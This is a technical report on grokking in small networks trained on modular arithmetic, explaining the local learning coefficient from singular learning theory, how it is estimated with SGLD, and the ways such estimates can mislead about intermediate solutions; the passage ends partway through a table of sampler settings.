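# Detecting stages of grokking with the local learning coefficient

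## What happens in grokking, and what would count as an intermediate solution?

Grokking is delayed generalisation in a neural network. The network first learns to answer every training example correctly while still failing on examples it has not seen. The failure on unseen examples can last many times as long as the fitting took. Then, with no change to the data or the training procedure, the network starts to get them right. Its training error stays close to zero throughout the delay, so the curves researchers usually plot show little of what is changing inside it.

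To learn more than those curves show, we can measure how complex the network's solution is at many saved copies of its weights (checkpoints) and look for steps in the result. One such measure is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which comes from singular learning theory and is lower for simpler solutions. If the LLC settled for a while at a level that matches neither memorisation nor generalisation, the network might have been solving the task in a third way during that time, but the plateau might also have a much less interesting cause.

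### The task and the original observation

Training changes a network's weights to lower its training loss, which measures how badly the network does on the training examples. On the tasks below, this loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer, averaged over examples. Test loss is the same measure on examples kept out of training. Many grokking experiments also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step, so a weight keeps its size only if it continues to help lower the loss.

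The standard task is addition modulo a prime number p, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On the twelve-hour clock that Quanta Magazine (2024) uses to explain it, 11 + 2 = 1. The network receives a and b as unrelated symbols, so nothing in the input shows that 5 follows 4, and it must output a + b mod p. For p = 113 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs. A typical experiment trains on 30% of them (3,830 pairs) and tests on the other 8,939. A network that gives every answer equal probability is right once in 113 tries and has a loss of about 4.73, the natural logarithm of 113. It can do better on the training pairs either by storing 3,830 separate answers or by finding the rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the rule as one shared operation that covers the full table of p² entries.

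Power, Burda and colleagues first reported the delay in their 2022 paper *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on tables of this kind. When they trained it on half of the table for division modulo 97, training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out pairs hardly moved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. The held-out loss got worse at first, rising from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell.

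The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On a related task, composing permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the network trained on 25–30% of the table, cutting the data by 1% lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With plenty of data, the training and test loss curves fall together, so there is no delay to study. For that reason, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses only 20% of the pairs to train on addition modulo 97.

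Some researchers use "grokking" more loosely, for any sudden improvement on unseen data. Kaarel and Dmitry disagree about this usage in their published dialogue, *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*. Dmitry reports that in most of the architectures he tried, the sudden improvement came long before training accuracy reached 50%. The older meaning, which includes the delay, is the relevant one for hidden stages, because the training curve flattens before the improvement only when there is a delay.

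### The Fourier circuit and its three phases

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs in the p = 113 task for 40,000 epochs (passes over the training data). It generalised after around 10,000 epochs, and they then worked out from the weights and activations how the finished network adds. Fitting the training pairs takes far less time. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public set of checkpoints for the same task and training fraction, training accuracy passes 99% at epoch 136.

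It adds by rotation. Place the 113 numbers at equal distances around a circle, and adding b to a means turning by the angle for a and then by the angle for b. A full turn leads back to the start, which takes care of "modulo 113" for free. The network does this on five circles at once, each with its own frequency k, so that the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113. In the network they analysed most closely the frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The computation runs as follows:

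1. The embedding, a learned lookup table at the input, turns a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles.
2. The middle layers multiply these together and obtain the sine and cosine of the summed angle, using the school identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its partner for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) and adds up the results for the five frequencies.

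The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 only where c is the correct sum. On a single circle the correct answer barely leads, since the runner-up scores about 0.998. But each circle has different runners-up, so summing over five circles puts the correct answer well ahead. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation, and this one is called the Fourier circuit. There is good evidence that the network works this way. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything in the output except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the last hidden layer that carry those frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

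Because they knew the finished circuit, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints using two further measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the Fourier circuit becomes good enough to work alone. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data after deleting those frequencies. While it stays low, the network is fitting the training pairs by memorization. They found that training had three phases.

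| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

So for 8,000 epochs the network was building the circuit that would later generalise, with no visible sign in either the training loss or the test loss. Only cleanup, when the network removes its memorising components, is visible in the test loss. Presumably the memorised weights had been distorting the answers on unseen pairs until then.

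*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains why memorisation comes first, with a proof that covers a broad class of networks. Early in training, the features that a network computes barely change, so it behaves like a simpler model with fixed features. Such a model can fit the training pairs but cannot generalise on modular addition unless it sees at least a constant fraction of all possible pairs. The common explanation for the later change to a generalising solution is efficiency. A memorising circuit needs additional weight for each example, whereas the Fourier circuit uses the same weights for all of them, so weight decay favours the Fourier circuit. Varma and colleagues proposed this account in 2023, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that experiments confirmed two of its predictions. One is "ungrokking", where a network that has generalised goes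 back to memorising after further training on a smaller dataset. The other is "semi-grokking", where delayed generalisation stops at a middling test accuracy. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) adds the condition that the memorising solution must have a much larger weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) than the generalising one. It reports grokking in all 20 of its runs on modular multiplication and none on sparse parity, a task without that gap.

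Explicit weight decay may not be essential to grokking. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without it or some other regularisation, but the million-step run by Power and colleagues used none. Dmitry calls it a myth that grokking needs weight decay.

### Two hypotheses about the wait

Almost everything above fits what this report calls the two-solution hypothesis, in which a run contains a memorising solution and a generalising one, and training shifts the balance between them. Nanda and colleagues state a gradual version when they write that behaviour on the training set "transitions smoothly" from memorisation to the Fourier algorithm. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) describes a more abrupt version from statistical physics, which treats grokking as a first-order phase transition, like freezing, between a memorising basin and a generalising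 one (a basin is a connected low-loss region of weight space around a solution). The versions differ in how quickly the generalising solution takes over, but both include only two solutions.

Under the staged hypothesis, a run passes through further solutions on the way, each a distinct way of computing the output. The best-documented case pointing in this direction is in *A Toy Model of Universality*, where Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained a network to compose the 120 permutations of five objects. They showed that the finished network combines two components. The "sign" records only whether a permutation takes an even or an odd number of swaps, and the "standard representation" treats a permutation as a movement in four-dimensional space. The network learned the sign around epoch 250 and the standard representation around epoch 50,000. For most of the run, it therefore had a rule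 that narrowed 120 possible answers to 60, but no general way of choosing among those 60.

The two hypotheses predict different curves for a complexity measure tracked over training. If there are only two solutions, the measure should rise while the network memorises, then fall once, gently or steeply, as the simpler circuit takes over. The curve may have plateaus (stretches where the measure stays nearly constant) at the top and bottom, but there is no reason to expect one anywhere else. If there are more solutions, the curve should look like a staircase, with extra plateaus and quick changes between them. The plateau heights should also repeat across runs. A run with a different random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights, may reach a given solution earlier or later, but that solution should have about the same complexity.

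The heights of intermediate plateaus are unlikely to agree more closely from seed to seed than those of finished solutions, and even finished networks differ. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five of the 56 available frequencies. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a wide two-layer network trained on the full table with p = 23 used all 11 frequencies.

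### When a plateau counts

A plateau on such a curve counts as an intermediate solution only if it meets three further conditions, each of which guards against a specific mistake.

A flat stretch means that one number has stopped changing, which can happen because training has slowed down or because two changes cancel out. Showing that the network has reached an intermediate solution therefore requires identifying the computation it performs at that checkpoint. This could be done much as Nanda and colleagues did for the finished network, by proposing how the network produces its output, deleting everything else, and checking whether the output stays the same.

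The computation also has to recur across seeds. The permutation example has trouble meeting this requirement, because Chughtai and colleagues found that both the number of components and the order in which networks learn them vary with the seed. A stage that appears in one run but not the next may be real, but it describes only that run. Averaging over seeds does not solve this problem and can mislead. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) reports that memorising and generalising optima may coexist when the amount of data is near the boundary between the two outcomes. If some seeds end in one and some in the other, the average curve will settle at a value that no individual network has.

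Finally, the state must not be a mixture of the two end solutions. In Nanda and colleagues' run, the rising excluded loss shows that the network relied less and less on memory and more and more on the Fourier circuit throughout the phase they named circuit formation. That phase therefore has no solution of its own, even though the losses stayed flat for 8,000 epochs. Learning the frequencies one at a time would not create intermediate solutions either. A single circle already singles out the correct answer, though only by a narrow margin, so a network with two circles and some memorised pairs still computes by the same two methods. This holds even though a complexity curve might well show five small steps if the network completes its five circles one after another. The sign component is a better candidate because on its own it computes something different from the full rule and coarser, but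 it does not yet meet the recurrence requirement.

A harder case is the memorising phase that He and colleagues describe for p = 23, with 75% of the pairs in training and weight decay of 2. They divide grokking into memorisation and two stages of generalisation, and they find structure already in the first. By step 1,000 the network had learned the pairs whose mirror image, (b, a) for (a, b), was also in the training set, while its accuracy on the remaining training pairs had dropped to zero and recovered only later. Once it had memorised all the training pairs, it also answered their mirror images in the test set correctly. It did not need to learn that order does not matter in addition, because it adds the two input vectors before doing anything else and so cannot distinguish (a, b) from (b, a).

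The network memorised by learning what He and colleagues call a "perturbed Fourier solution", in which each neuron carries many frequencies at once. Weight decay later prunes all but the strongest. This solution counts as memorising because it fits the training pairs and fails on every pair the network had not seen in either order, but its structure is a noisy version of the generalising solution's. The perturbed solution therefore does not clearly support the staged hypothesis, though it casts doubt on the idea that two separate circuits compete inside one network. It also makes the test for mixtures harder to apply, because that test assumes that one can tell which weights belong to which solution, and in this network the same neurons serve both.

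## What does the local learning coefficient measure?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures a network's complexity at a particular setting of its weights, by how much room there is to move the weights nearby without raising the loss. It can therefore change during a grokking run while the architecture stays the same, as a complexity measure for grokking must. The number of weights, the simplest measure, is unsuitable because it is identical for the memorising solution and the generalising one.

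### Why counting weights fails

In classical statistics, the number of parameters works well as a measure of complexity because each parameter does a separate job. A straight-line fit has a slope and an intercept, and changing either one changes the line. The parameters of a neural network don't do separate jobs. In a tiny network with one input and two weights in a row, f(x) = w₁w₂x, only the product of the weights matters, so (1, 6), (2, 3) and (−2, −3) all compute 6x. In a larger network, swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections leaves the function unchanged.

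A model is *regular* if different weights always give different predictions and every small change to the weights has a first-order effect on those predictions. All other models, including neural networks, are *singular*. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, points out that singular models violate the assumptions behind two classical tools, PAC bounds and asymptotic normality. PAC bounds guarantee a level of accuracy on unseen data, and asymptotic normality means that uncertainty about the weights approaches a bell curve as data accumulates.

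Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed using algebraic geometry, covers these models too. Watanabe's learning coefficient describes a whole model class. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) adapts it to the neighbourhood of a single solution, so we can compare two solutions that the same network could reach.

### Volume near a minimum

Let w* be a local minimum of the loss L. In the formal definition L is the population loss, the average over the whole distribution that the examples come from. Choose a small tolerance ε and collect all the weights in a small ball around w* whose loss is less than L(w*) + ε. Call their volume V(ε). As the tolerance shrinks, so does the volume, and for very small ε it follows the law

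V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

- λ is the LLC, the exponent that sets how fast the volume shrinks.
- m is the local multiplicity, a positive whole number. It contributes only a slowly varying logarithm, which disappears when m = 1.
- c is a positive constant that absorbs everything else, including how steep the basin is.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) omits the logarithm and uses V(ε) ~ ε^λ. Halving the tolerance then multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so it takes about λ more bits to specify weights that are twice as accurate. In this sense, λ measures complexity. When λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby weights remain almost as good as w*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this high degeneracy.

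In a regular model with d weights, the loss near its minimum is a bowl, L ≈ a₁w₁² + … + a_d w_d², if we measure the weights from w* along suitable axes. A tolerance of ε lets weight i move about √(ε/aᵢ) in either direction. Each direction contributes a factor of ε^(1/2), so the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. The steepness values aᵢ affect only c. Because 2λ equals the number of weights in a regular model, it serves as an effective number of parameters. In singular models it can be much smaller than d.

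The table gives exact volumes for some simple losses, with all weights between −1 and 1 and the minimum at zero.

| Loss | V(ε) | λ | m | Shrinkage of V when ε falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 10 times |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 3.2 times |
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 1 | 100 times |
| (w₁w₂)² | 2ε^(1/2)(−log ε) + 4ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 2 | 7.1 times |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2) | 1/4 | 1 | 3.1 times |

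The losses w² and w⁴ each depend on one weight and have a single minimum, but w⁴ is much flatter near it. Cutting the tolerance on the loss a hundredfold shrinks the volume of weights within that tolerance to a tenth of its size for w² and to nearly a third for w⁴.

When the correct output is always zero, the two-weight network above has loss (w₁w₂)². The loss is zero wherever either weight is zero, so the best weights form two lines that cross at the origin. The network has two weights, but its λ is 1/2, the same as for a regular model with one weight. The multiplicity of 2 reflects the extra low-loss volume around the crossing, which is why the volume shrinks by a factor of 7.1 here instead of 10.

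When the loss is a product of even powers, as in the last two rows, λ follows a simple rule. A weight with exponent 2k contributes 1/(2k), λ is the smallest contribution, and m is the number of weights that make that contribution. Actual networks rarely have losses of this form. Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry, guarantees that a change of coordinates can put a suitably smooth loss in this form, though the rule then needs a correction for how the new coordinates stretch volume. Finding those coordinates is very hard, and exact values of λ are known for only a few kinds of model. For other networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling weights around a checkpoint.

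We don't use the volume itself because it depends on how we parameterize the network. With ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and block negative ones, we can double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones without changing the function, but this stretches the basin in some directions and squeezes it in others. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves λ and m unchanged. Near w*, such a change can multiply volumes only by factors between two fixed positive numbers, and those factors are absorbed into c. Measures based on curvature, the second derivatives of the loss, don't have this invariance.

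### Free energy and the amount of data

The LLC matters because it controls which basin is most probable under Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner keeps a distribution over weights. It starts from a prior and multiplies the prior density at each w by exp(−nLₙ(w)), where n is the number of training examples and Lₙ is the training loss. With cross-entropy loss, this factor is the probability that the network with weights w gives to all n correct answers together. Integrating this product over a region gives the region's total posterior weight, and the negative logarithm of that total is the region's free energy F. If two regions differ by 5 in free energy, the one with the lower value has e⁵, or about 150, times the posterior weight of the other.

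We can get F from the volume law with a rough argument. Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much less than 1/n keep nearly all of their posterior weight, while those well above 1/n lose nearly all of it. The region's total is therefore roughly exp(−nLₙ(w*)) times V(1/n), and V(1/n) is about c n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives

F ≈ nLₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + constant

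For most purposes the first two terms are enough, F ≈ nL + λ log n. Watanabe's theory supplies the rigorous version.

The inaccuracy term is proportional to n, whereas the complexity term grows only with log n. Carroll's post *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* concludes that a simple but inaccurate solution can be preferred on a limited dataset, but with enough data the preferred solution must be the simplest of the most accurate ones.

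Suppose basin A has an excess loss of 0.01 and λ = 10, while basin B has no excess loss and λ = 20. Their free energies differ by

F_A − F_B = 0.01n − 10 ln n

This is zero where n / ln n = 1,000, at n ≈ 9,118. Bayesian learning favours the simpler basin A below that number of examples and the more accurate basin B above it. The switch is fairly abrupt. If the remaining constants are equal, the odds are about 19,000 to 1 for A at 8,000 examples and about 2,700 to 1 for B at 10,000. Researchers call this a first-order Bayesian phase transition and have observed such switches in a toy network.

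### Why the theory predicts no delay

It is tempting to read that switch as a picture of grokking, with n standing for training time. But a grokking run has a fixed dataset. Nanda and colleagues' network saw the same 3,830 pairs throughout, and both of its solutions had a training loss close to zero, so the nL terms nearly cancel:

F_mem − F_gen ≈ (λ_mem − λ_gen) log n

If the generalising solution has the lower LLC, Bayesian learning prefers it at this fixed n. The preference can be enormous. An LLC difference of 10 at n = 3,830 gives odds of about e⁸² to 1. (The training losses do have to be very close for this comparison to work. A difference of only 0.01 in loss changes the free energy by 38 here, as much as an LLC difference of 4.6.)

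These formulas don't include the number of training steps. An ideal Bayesian learner with 3,830 pairs would favour the generalising solution from the start, without a memorising period, so the theory by itself predicts no delay. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) uses the LLC only to rank basins, and attributes the timing of the move between them to the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. On this view, the delay is the time the optimiser needs to get from the memorising basin, which it reaches first, to the generalising basin, which the theory ranks higher.

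Even the ranking is less certain than the formula implies. The LLC is defined using the population loss, on which a memorising solution does badly. Such a solution generally isn't a minimum of that loss, and strictly speaking it then has no LLC. Cullen and colleagues get around this by studying the loss landscape of the fixed training set, where a memorising solution has near-zero loss. But Watanabe's theorems describe the limit of many independent examples from one distribution, so they are at best an approximation for a single small dataset.

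The same caution applies to Watanabe's result that a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data, beyond what is unavoidable, is about λ/n. This result doesn't explain why the LLC should fall as a network generalises, because it assumes the learner has settled on the best weights for the population loss, and a network that has only memorised is far from those weights.

There is also no guarantee that the generalising solution has the lower LLC. Lau and colleagues show this with a deliberately artificial model, partly in reply to a criticism of singular learning theory by Skalse. The model has a single weight w between 0 and 1:

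f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

Here f₁ is a simple rule, such as returning the input, and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the table is the right answer, the best weight is w = 0. Near w = 0 the output is off by a multiple of w⁸, so the squared error grows like w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. If the simple rule is right, the best weight is w = 1, the squared error grows like the square of the distance from it, and λ = 1/2. The lookup table therefore has the lower λ and counts as simpler than the rule. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived, because the weights of a real network seem closer to the source code of a program than to a setting that blends two finished programs. That seems right to me as a description of most networks, but an intuition about source code can't establish that λ_mem exceeds λ_gen on modular addition, which has to be calculated or measured.

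### Does ordinary training follow the Bayesian preference?

The usual argument that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) favors basins with a low LLC is based on its noise. SGD computes each step from a small random batch of examples, so every step combines the true downhill direction with a random error. When the steps and batches are small, the weights move much like a particle that drifts downhill while something jostles it at random, a process called Langevin dynamics. If the jostling is equally strong in all directions, in the long run the particle visits each region in proportion to its posterior weight, adjusted by a "temperature" that rises with the step size and falls with the batch size. It visits basins with more low-loss volume more often, so given enough time, SGD should usually be in a basin with a low LLC.

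Some experimental evidence fits this. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. Larger steps and smaller batches, both of which add noise, were associated with lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy, although the training loss reached zero in most runs. But these comparisons are between separate runs, so they don't show that noise moves any one network from a complex basin to a simpler one.

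The argument has a more specific weakness for grokking, because it relies on SGD noise between fitting the training data and generalizing, when that noise is weakest. The noise arises because different training examples produce different gradients. Once the network fits every training example, each example's gradient is close to zero, so the gradients differ very little. The noise also isn't equally strong in all directions, and it vanishes if every step uses the full training set.

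The argument's appeal to the long run is also a problem. A network that spends thousands of epochs in the memorising basin while the posterior strongly favours the generalising one is not yet sampling from that posterior, so at most we can use the argument to predict where the run should end up. Lau and colleagues note that the link between a low LLC and what a model tends to learn is rigorous only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect that it holds for SGD too. Cullen and colleagues likewise list the connection as an open problem.

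Weight decay makes the causes harder to separate because it can push a run from the memorising basin towards the Fourier circuit independently of the LLC. Either cause could therefore explain a run that ends at a lower LLC.

### What a difference in LLC tells us

Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023), in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, propose that different LLC values show that two models are qualitatively different, but that equal values are inconclusive.

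Networks that compute different functions, or the same function with different frequencies, can have the same LLC. In a regular model, every minimum has λ = d/2, no matter what function it computes. If we relabel every number a as 2a modulo 113 at the input and output of Nanda and colleagues' main network, it still adds correctly, but its five frequencies change from 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 to 9, 28, 29, 31 and 43. Relabelling only rearranges the weights, so the LLC over the full table of pairs stays exactly the same.

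The claim about different values is true of geometry but too strong if it refers to what the network computes. Smooth changes of coordinates preserve λ, so if two solutions have different LLCs, the loss must have different shapes around them. But both solutions can still compute the same function. For example, f(x) = w₁w₂²x has the loss w₁²w₂⁴ from the table when the correct output is always zero. At w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1 the loss grows like w₁² and λ = 1/2. At w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 it grows like w₂⁴ and λ = 1/4. We can move from the first point to the second through the origin while the output stays at zero. The LLC would stay at 1/2 until the origin, drop to 1/4 there and remain at that value, giving a clean step between two plateaus even though the network's function never changed.

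Something similar may happen in trained networks. Cullen and colleagues trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 53 with 100 random seeds, and the average LLC estimate kept falling after training and validation accuracy levelled off. They interpret this as the network simplifying its internal representation while the learned classifier stays the same.

A new level on an LLC curve is a good reason to examine the network at those checkpoints. But even with exact LLC values, neither a new level nor a flat curve can show whether the network has changed its algorithm. When the values are estimates, a difference between two checkpoints may also come from the sampling procedure.

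## How is it estimated at a checkpoint, and what can go wrong?

To estimate the LLC at a checkpoint, we randomly perturb the weights while keeping them near the checkpoint, and measure the average rise in training loss. The smaller the rise, the lower the LLC. Lau and colleagues turned this idea into a practical estimator. It needs only the training data, but we have to choose its settings by hand.

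### From the volume law to an average loss

Suppose we sample weights near the checkpoint w* with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w)), where L is now the training loss, n is the number of training examples, and β is the inverse temperature. At β = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian learning, while a smaller β gives a "hotter" sampler that visits weights with higher losses.

By the volume law, and ignoring its logarithm, the amount of weight space with an excess loss close to ε grows like ε^(λ−1). If we multiply this by exp(−nβε) and take the average, the mean excess loss comes out as λ/(nβ). Turning that around gives the estimator:

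λ̂ = nβ (E[L(w)] − L(w*))

E[L(w)] is the average loss over the sampled weights. Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n because Watanabe showed that, with this β, the average of nL matches the two main terms of the free energy, nL(w*) + λ log n. The rougher argument above works at any β, provided the sampled weights have low enough excess loss for the volume law to hold.

Addition modulo 53 has 2,809 input pairs. Training on 40% of them gives n ≈ 1,124, log n ≈ 7.02 and nβ = n/log n ≈ 160. If the loss is 0.01 at the checkpoint and averages 0.51 over the samples, then λ̂ = 160 × (0.51 − 0.01) = 80. An error of 0.01 in the average loss would shift λ̂ by 1.6.

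### The sampler

Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes noisy gradient steps starting from the checkpoint. Each step changes the weights as follows:

w ← w − (η/2) [nβ g + γ (w − w*)] + √η ξ

- g is the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of m training examples (a minibatch).
- γ is the localisation strength, which sets how hard each step pulls the weights back towards w*.
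- ξ is fresh random noise for every weight, from a bell curve with variance 1.
- η is the step size, which scales both the movement and the noise.

One run of the sampler, called a chain, looks like this:

```
w = w*
losses = []
for t = 1 to T:
    pick a random minibatch B
    if t > burn_in:
        add the loss of w on B to losses
    g = gradient of the loss on B at w
    w = w - (η/2) * (nβ*g + γ*(w - w*)) + sqrt(η) * noise
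return nβ * (mean(losses) - full training loss at w*)
```

The chain starts at w*, where the loss is unusually low, so including its early losses would lower the average. We therefore discard an initial stretch of the chain, called the burn-in. Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of every chain in their main experiments. Researchers usually run several chains with different random noise and average the results.

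### What the pull and the temperature do to the reading

Without the pull, a chain could move to a different solution. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the aim as choosing γ, the strength of the pull, so that the samples cover the basin around the checkpoint but leave out nearby minima. Lau and colleagues recommend values between 1 and 10, and warn that too strong a pull overwhelms the gradient, so the samples no longer reflect the shape of the loss.

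For a bowl-shaped loss we can work out the size of this effect. Suppose the loss rises by ½hu² when we move a distance u in some direction, so that h is the curvature. Each such direction adds ½ to the true LLC. A chain that has settled down adds this much to the estimate instead:

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

This is close to ½ when nβh is much larger than γ, and close to zero when nβh is much smaller. In effect, the estimator counts the directions whose curvature is above roughly γ/(nβ). Three directions with curvatures of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 have a true LLC of 1.5, but with nβ = 160 the estimate is 1.28 for γ = 1 and 0.99 for γ = 5.

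The pull can also change which of two solutions looks more complex. Suppose solution A has ten directions with curvature 1, solution B has sixteen directions with curvature 0.03, and all other directions are perfectly flat. Their true LLCs are 5 and 8. With nβ = 160 and γ = 1, the estimates are 5.0 and 6.6, in the right order. With γ = 5, they are 4.8 and 3.9, so B looks simpler than A. Both values of γ are within the recommended range.

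Raising the sampler's temperature by lowering nβ has a similar effect, because a direction then needs more curvature to count toward the estimate. In the three-direction example with γ = 5, lowering nβ from 160 to 30 reduces the estimate from 0.99 to 0.64. A higher temperature always lowers the estimate in a bowl, but elsewhere it can raise the estimate, for instance if the chain can then reach a broad region whose loss is slightly above that of its starting basin.

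A higher temperature (smaller nβ) also moves the samples further from the regime that defines the LLC, where excess loss is very small and the volume law holds. If λ is 80, the average excess loss is 0.5 at nβ = 160 but 2.7 at nβ = 30. Guessing among 53 answers gives a cross-entropy loss of 3.97, so the samples at nβ = 30 are typically two thirds of the way from a perfect fit to guessing, which is outside that regime.

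Watanabe's theory doesn't determine which β to use. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) restates his theorem, under which the estimator is unbiased in the limit of large n for any β of the form β₀/log n. With 1,124 examples, nβ = 30 corresponds to β₀ ≈ 0.19, which is allowed, but the theorem doesn't give the size of the error at that n. It also assumes that sampling stays within a bounded region, whereas the pull only makes distant weights improbable. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the estimator still gives the correct LLC under suitable conditions on γ, but leave the proof to future work.

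### Chains that diverge or never settle

In Lau and colleagues' experience, the step size η matters more than any other setting. In the bowl example, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − η(nβh + γ)/2, apart from the noise. If η(nβh + γ) exceeds 4, each step overshoots by more than the last and the chain diverges, giving a huge estimate or a numerical error.

The estimate goes wrong well before the chain diverges. At half the limit, the chain spreads out with twice the correct variance, so that direction contributes twice what it should. With η = 0.003, nβ = 160 and γ = 5, a chain diverges at a curvature of about 8.3 and doubles the contribution at about 4.1. If a basin became steeper for a while in the middle of training, the sampler alone could produce a bump in the LLC curve, even though the same settings worked well before and after.

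If the steps are too small, the chain doesn't have time to spread out. It needs several times 2/(η(nβh + γ)) steps to settle in a direction with curvature h, and until then the estimate is too low. In the extreme case, the noise has moved every weight by about the same small amount and the gradient has hardly affected the chain. The rise in loss is then proportional to the Hessian trace, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss along all the weights, so the estimate measures average curvature rather than the local learning coefficient.

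The loss trace, a plot of the loss at each step of the chain, helps detect both problems. It should rise from its starting value and then stay flat. Lau and colleagues caution that even a slight upward slope can mean a significant underestimate of the coefficient.

They also borrow a diagnostic from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, a slower sampler that accepts or rejects each step to correct numerical errors. SGLD accepts every step, but we can still calculate the probability with which the other algorithm would have accepted it. Lau and colleagues aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. (For values below this range they advise increasing the step size, which must be a slip, since smaller steps are what reduces the error.)

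Minibatches add extra noise, as they do in SGD. For a single weight, the variance of this noise relative to the intended noise is about η(nβ)²s²/(4m), where s² is the variance of the gradient across examples. The extra noise acts like additional heat that the formula for λ̂ doesn't account for, so it tends to push the estimate up. Smaller steps and larger batches both reduce it. On a small ReLU network, Lau and colleagues found SGLD just as accurate as a sampler that uses the full training set.

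### When the checkpoint is not a minimum

Although the true LLC can't be negative, its estimate is negative when the average sampled loss is lower than the loss at the checkpoint. This can happen when a chain leaves a real minimum and enters a basin with lower loss. During training, a more common cause is that the checkpoint isn't at a minimum. The definition of the LLC then doesn't apply, and the chain moves toward lower loss, as training would.

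Suppose the loss slopes steadily in one direction, with a gradient of length |g|. The chain slides until the pull balances the slope, and the slide changes the estimate by

−(nβ)² |g|² / γ

For nβ = 160, γ = 5 and |g| = 0.1, this error is −51. We would notice a negative total, but if the surrounding directions contribute 80, the estimate is 29, which looks reasonable. If the gradient then shrinks during training, λ̂ rises from 29 to 80 even though the curvature of the basin stays the same. With nβ = 30 the error is only −1.8, so a hotter sampler has an advantage here.

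This problem may persist even after a network has fitted its training data, for two reasons. First, training with weight decay settles where the slope of the loss balances the decay, which isn't a minimum of the loss alone. Lau and colleagues left the penalty on large weights out of the sampled loss even for networks they had trained with one. Second, under cross-entropy, a network that answers every training example correctly can usually lower the loss further just by scaling up its outputs, so the loss may have no minimum at any finite weights.

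The usual remedies for negative estimates have drawbacks. With smaller steps or shorter chains, sampling may end before the chain has explored the basin, and a stronger pull toward the checkpoint keeps the chain from exploring the flatter directions.

Panickssery and Vaintrob used a different remedy in their 2023 hackathon project, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*. They restricted the sampling to directions orthogonal to the gradient. We can do this by computing the gradient g at the checkpoint and subtracting from every step v its component along g:

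v − (v·g / |g|²) g

The chain then stays on a flat slice through the checkpoint on which the loss has no initial slope, so the error above vanishes. Leaving out one direction loses little, since in a bowl a single direction contributes at most ½ to the LLC. But the correction removes only the slope at the starting point, so the chain can still slide if the loss curves downwards in some direction, as at a saddle point. The result also isn't an estimate of the LLC as defined, because the checkpoint still isn't a minimum. It describes the shape of the loss on one slice, which may be informative, but the theorems about free energy don't apply to it.

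### How far the settings vary

The two recent sets of grokking experiments on addition modulo 53 used quite different sampler settings. Lakkapragada used a step size of 0.003, γ = 5 and 500 steps, but does not report β, the number of chains or the burn-in. Cullen and colleagues appear to have used a step size of 0.0001, γ = 5, β = 30/n and three chains, discarding the first 100 steps of each and keeping the next 600. Lau and colleagues used different settings again for larger networks.

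| Experiment | Step size η | γ | Steps | nβ | Drift of an unused weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, linear networks with about 100 million weights | 0.00000002 | 1 | 50,000 | 72,400 | 0.03 |
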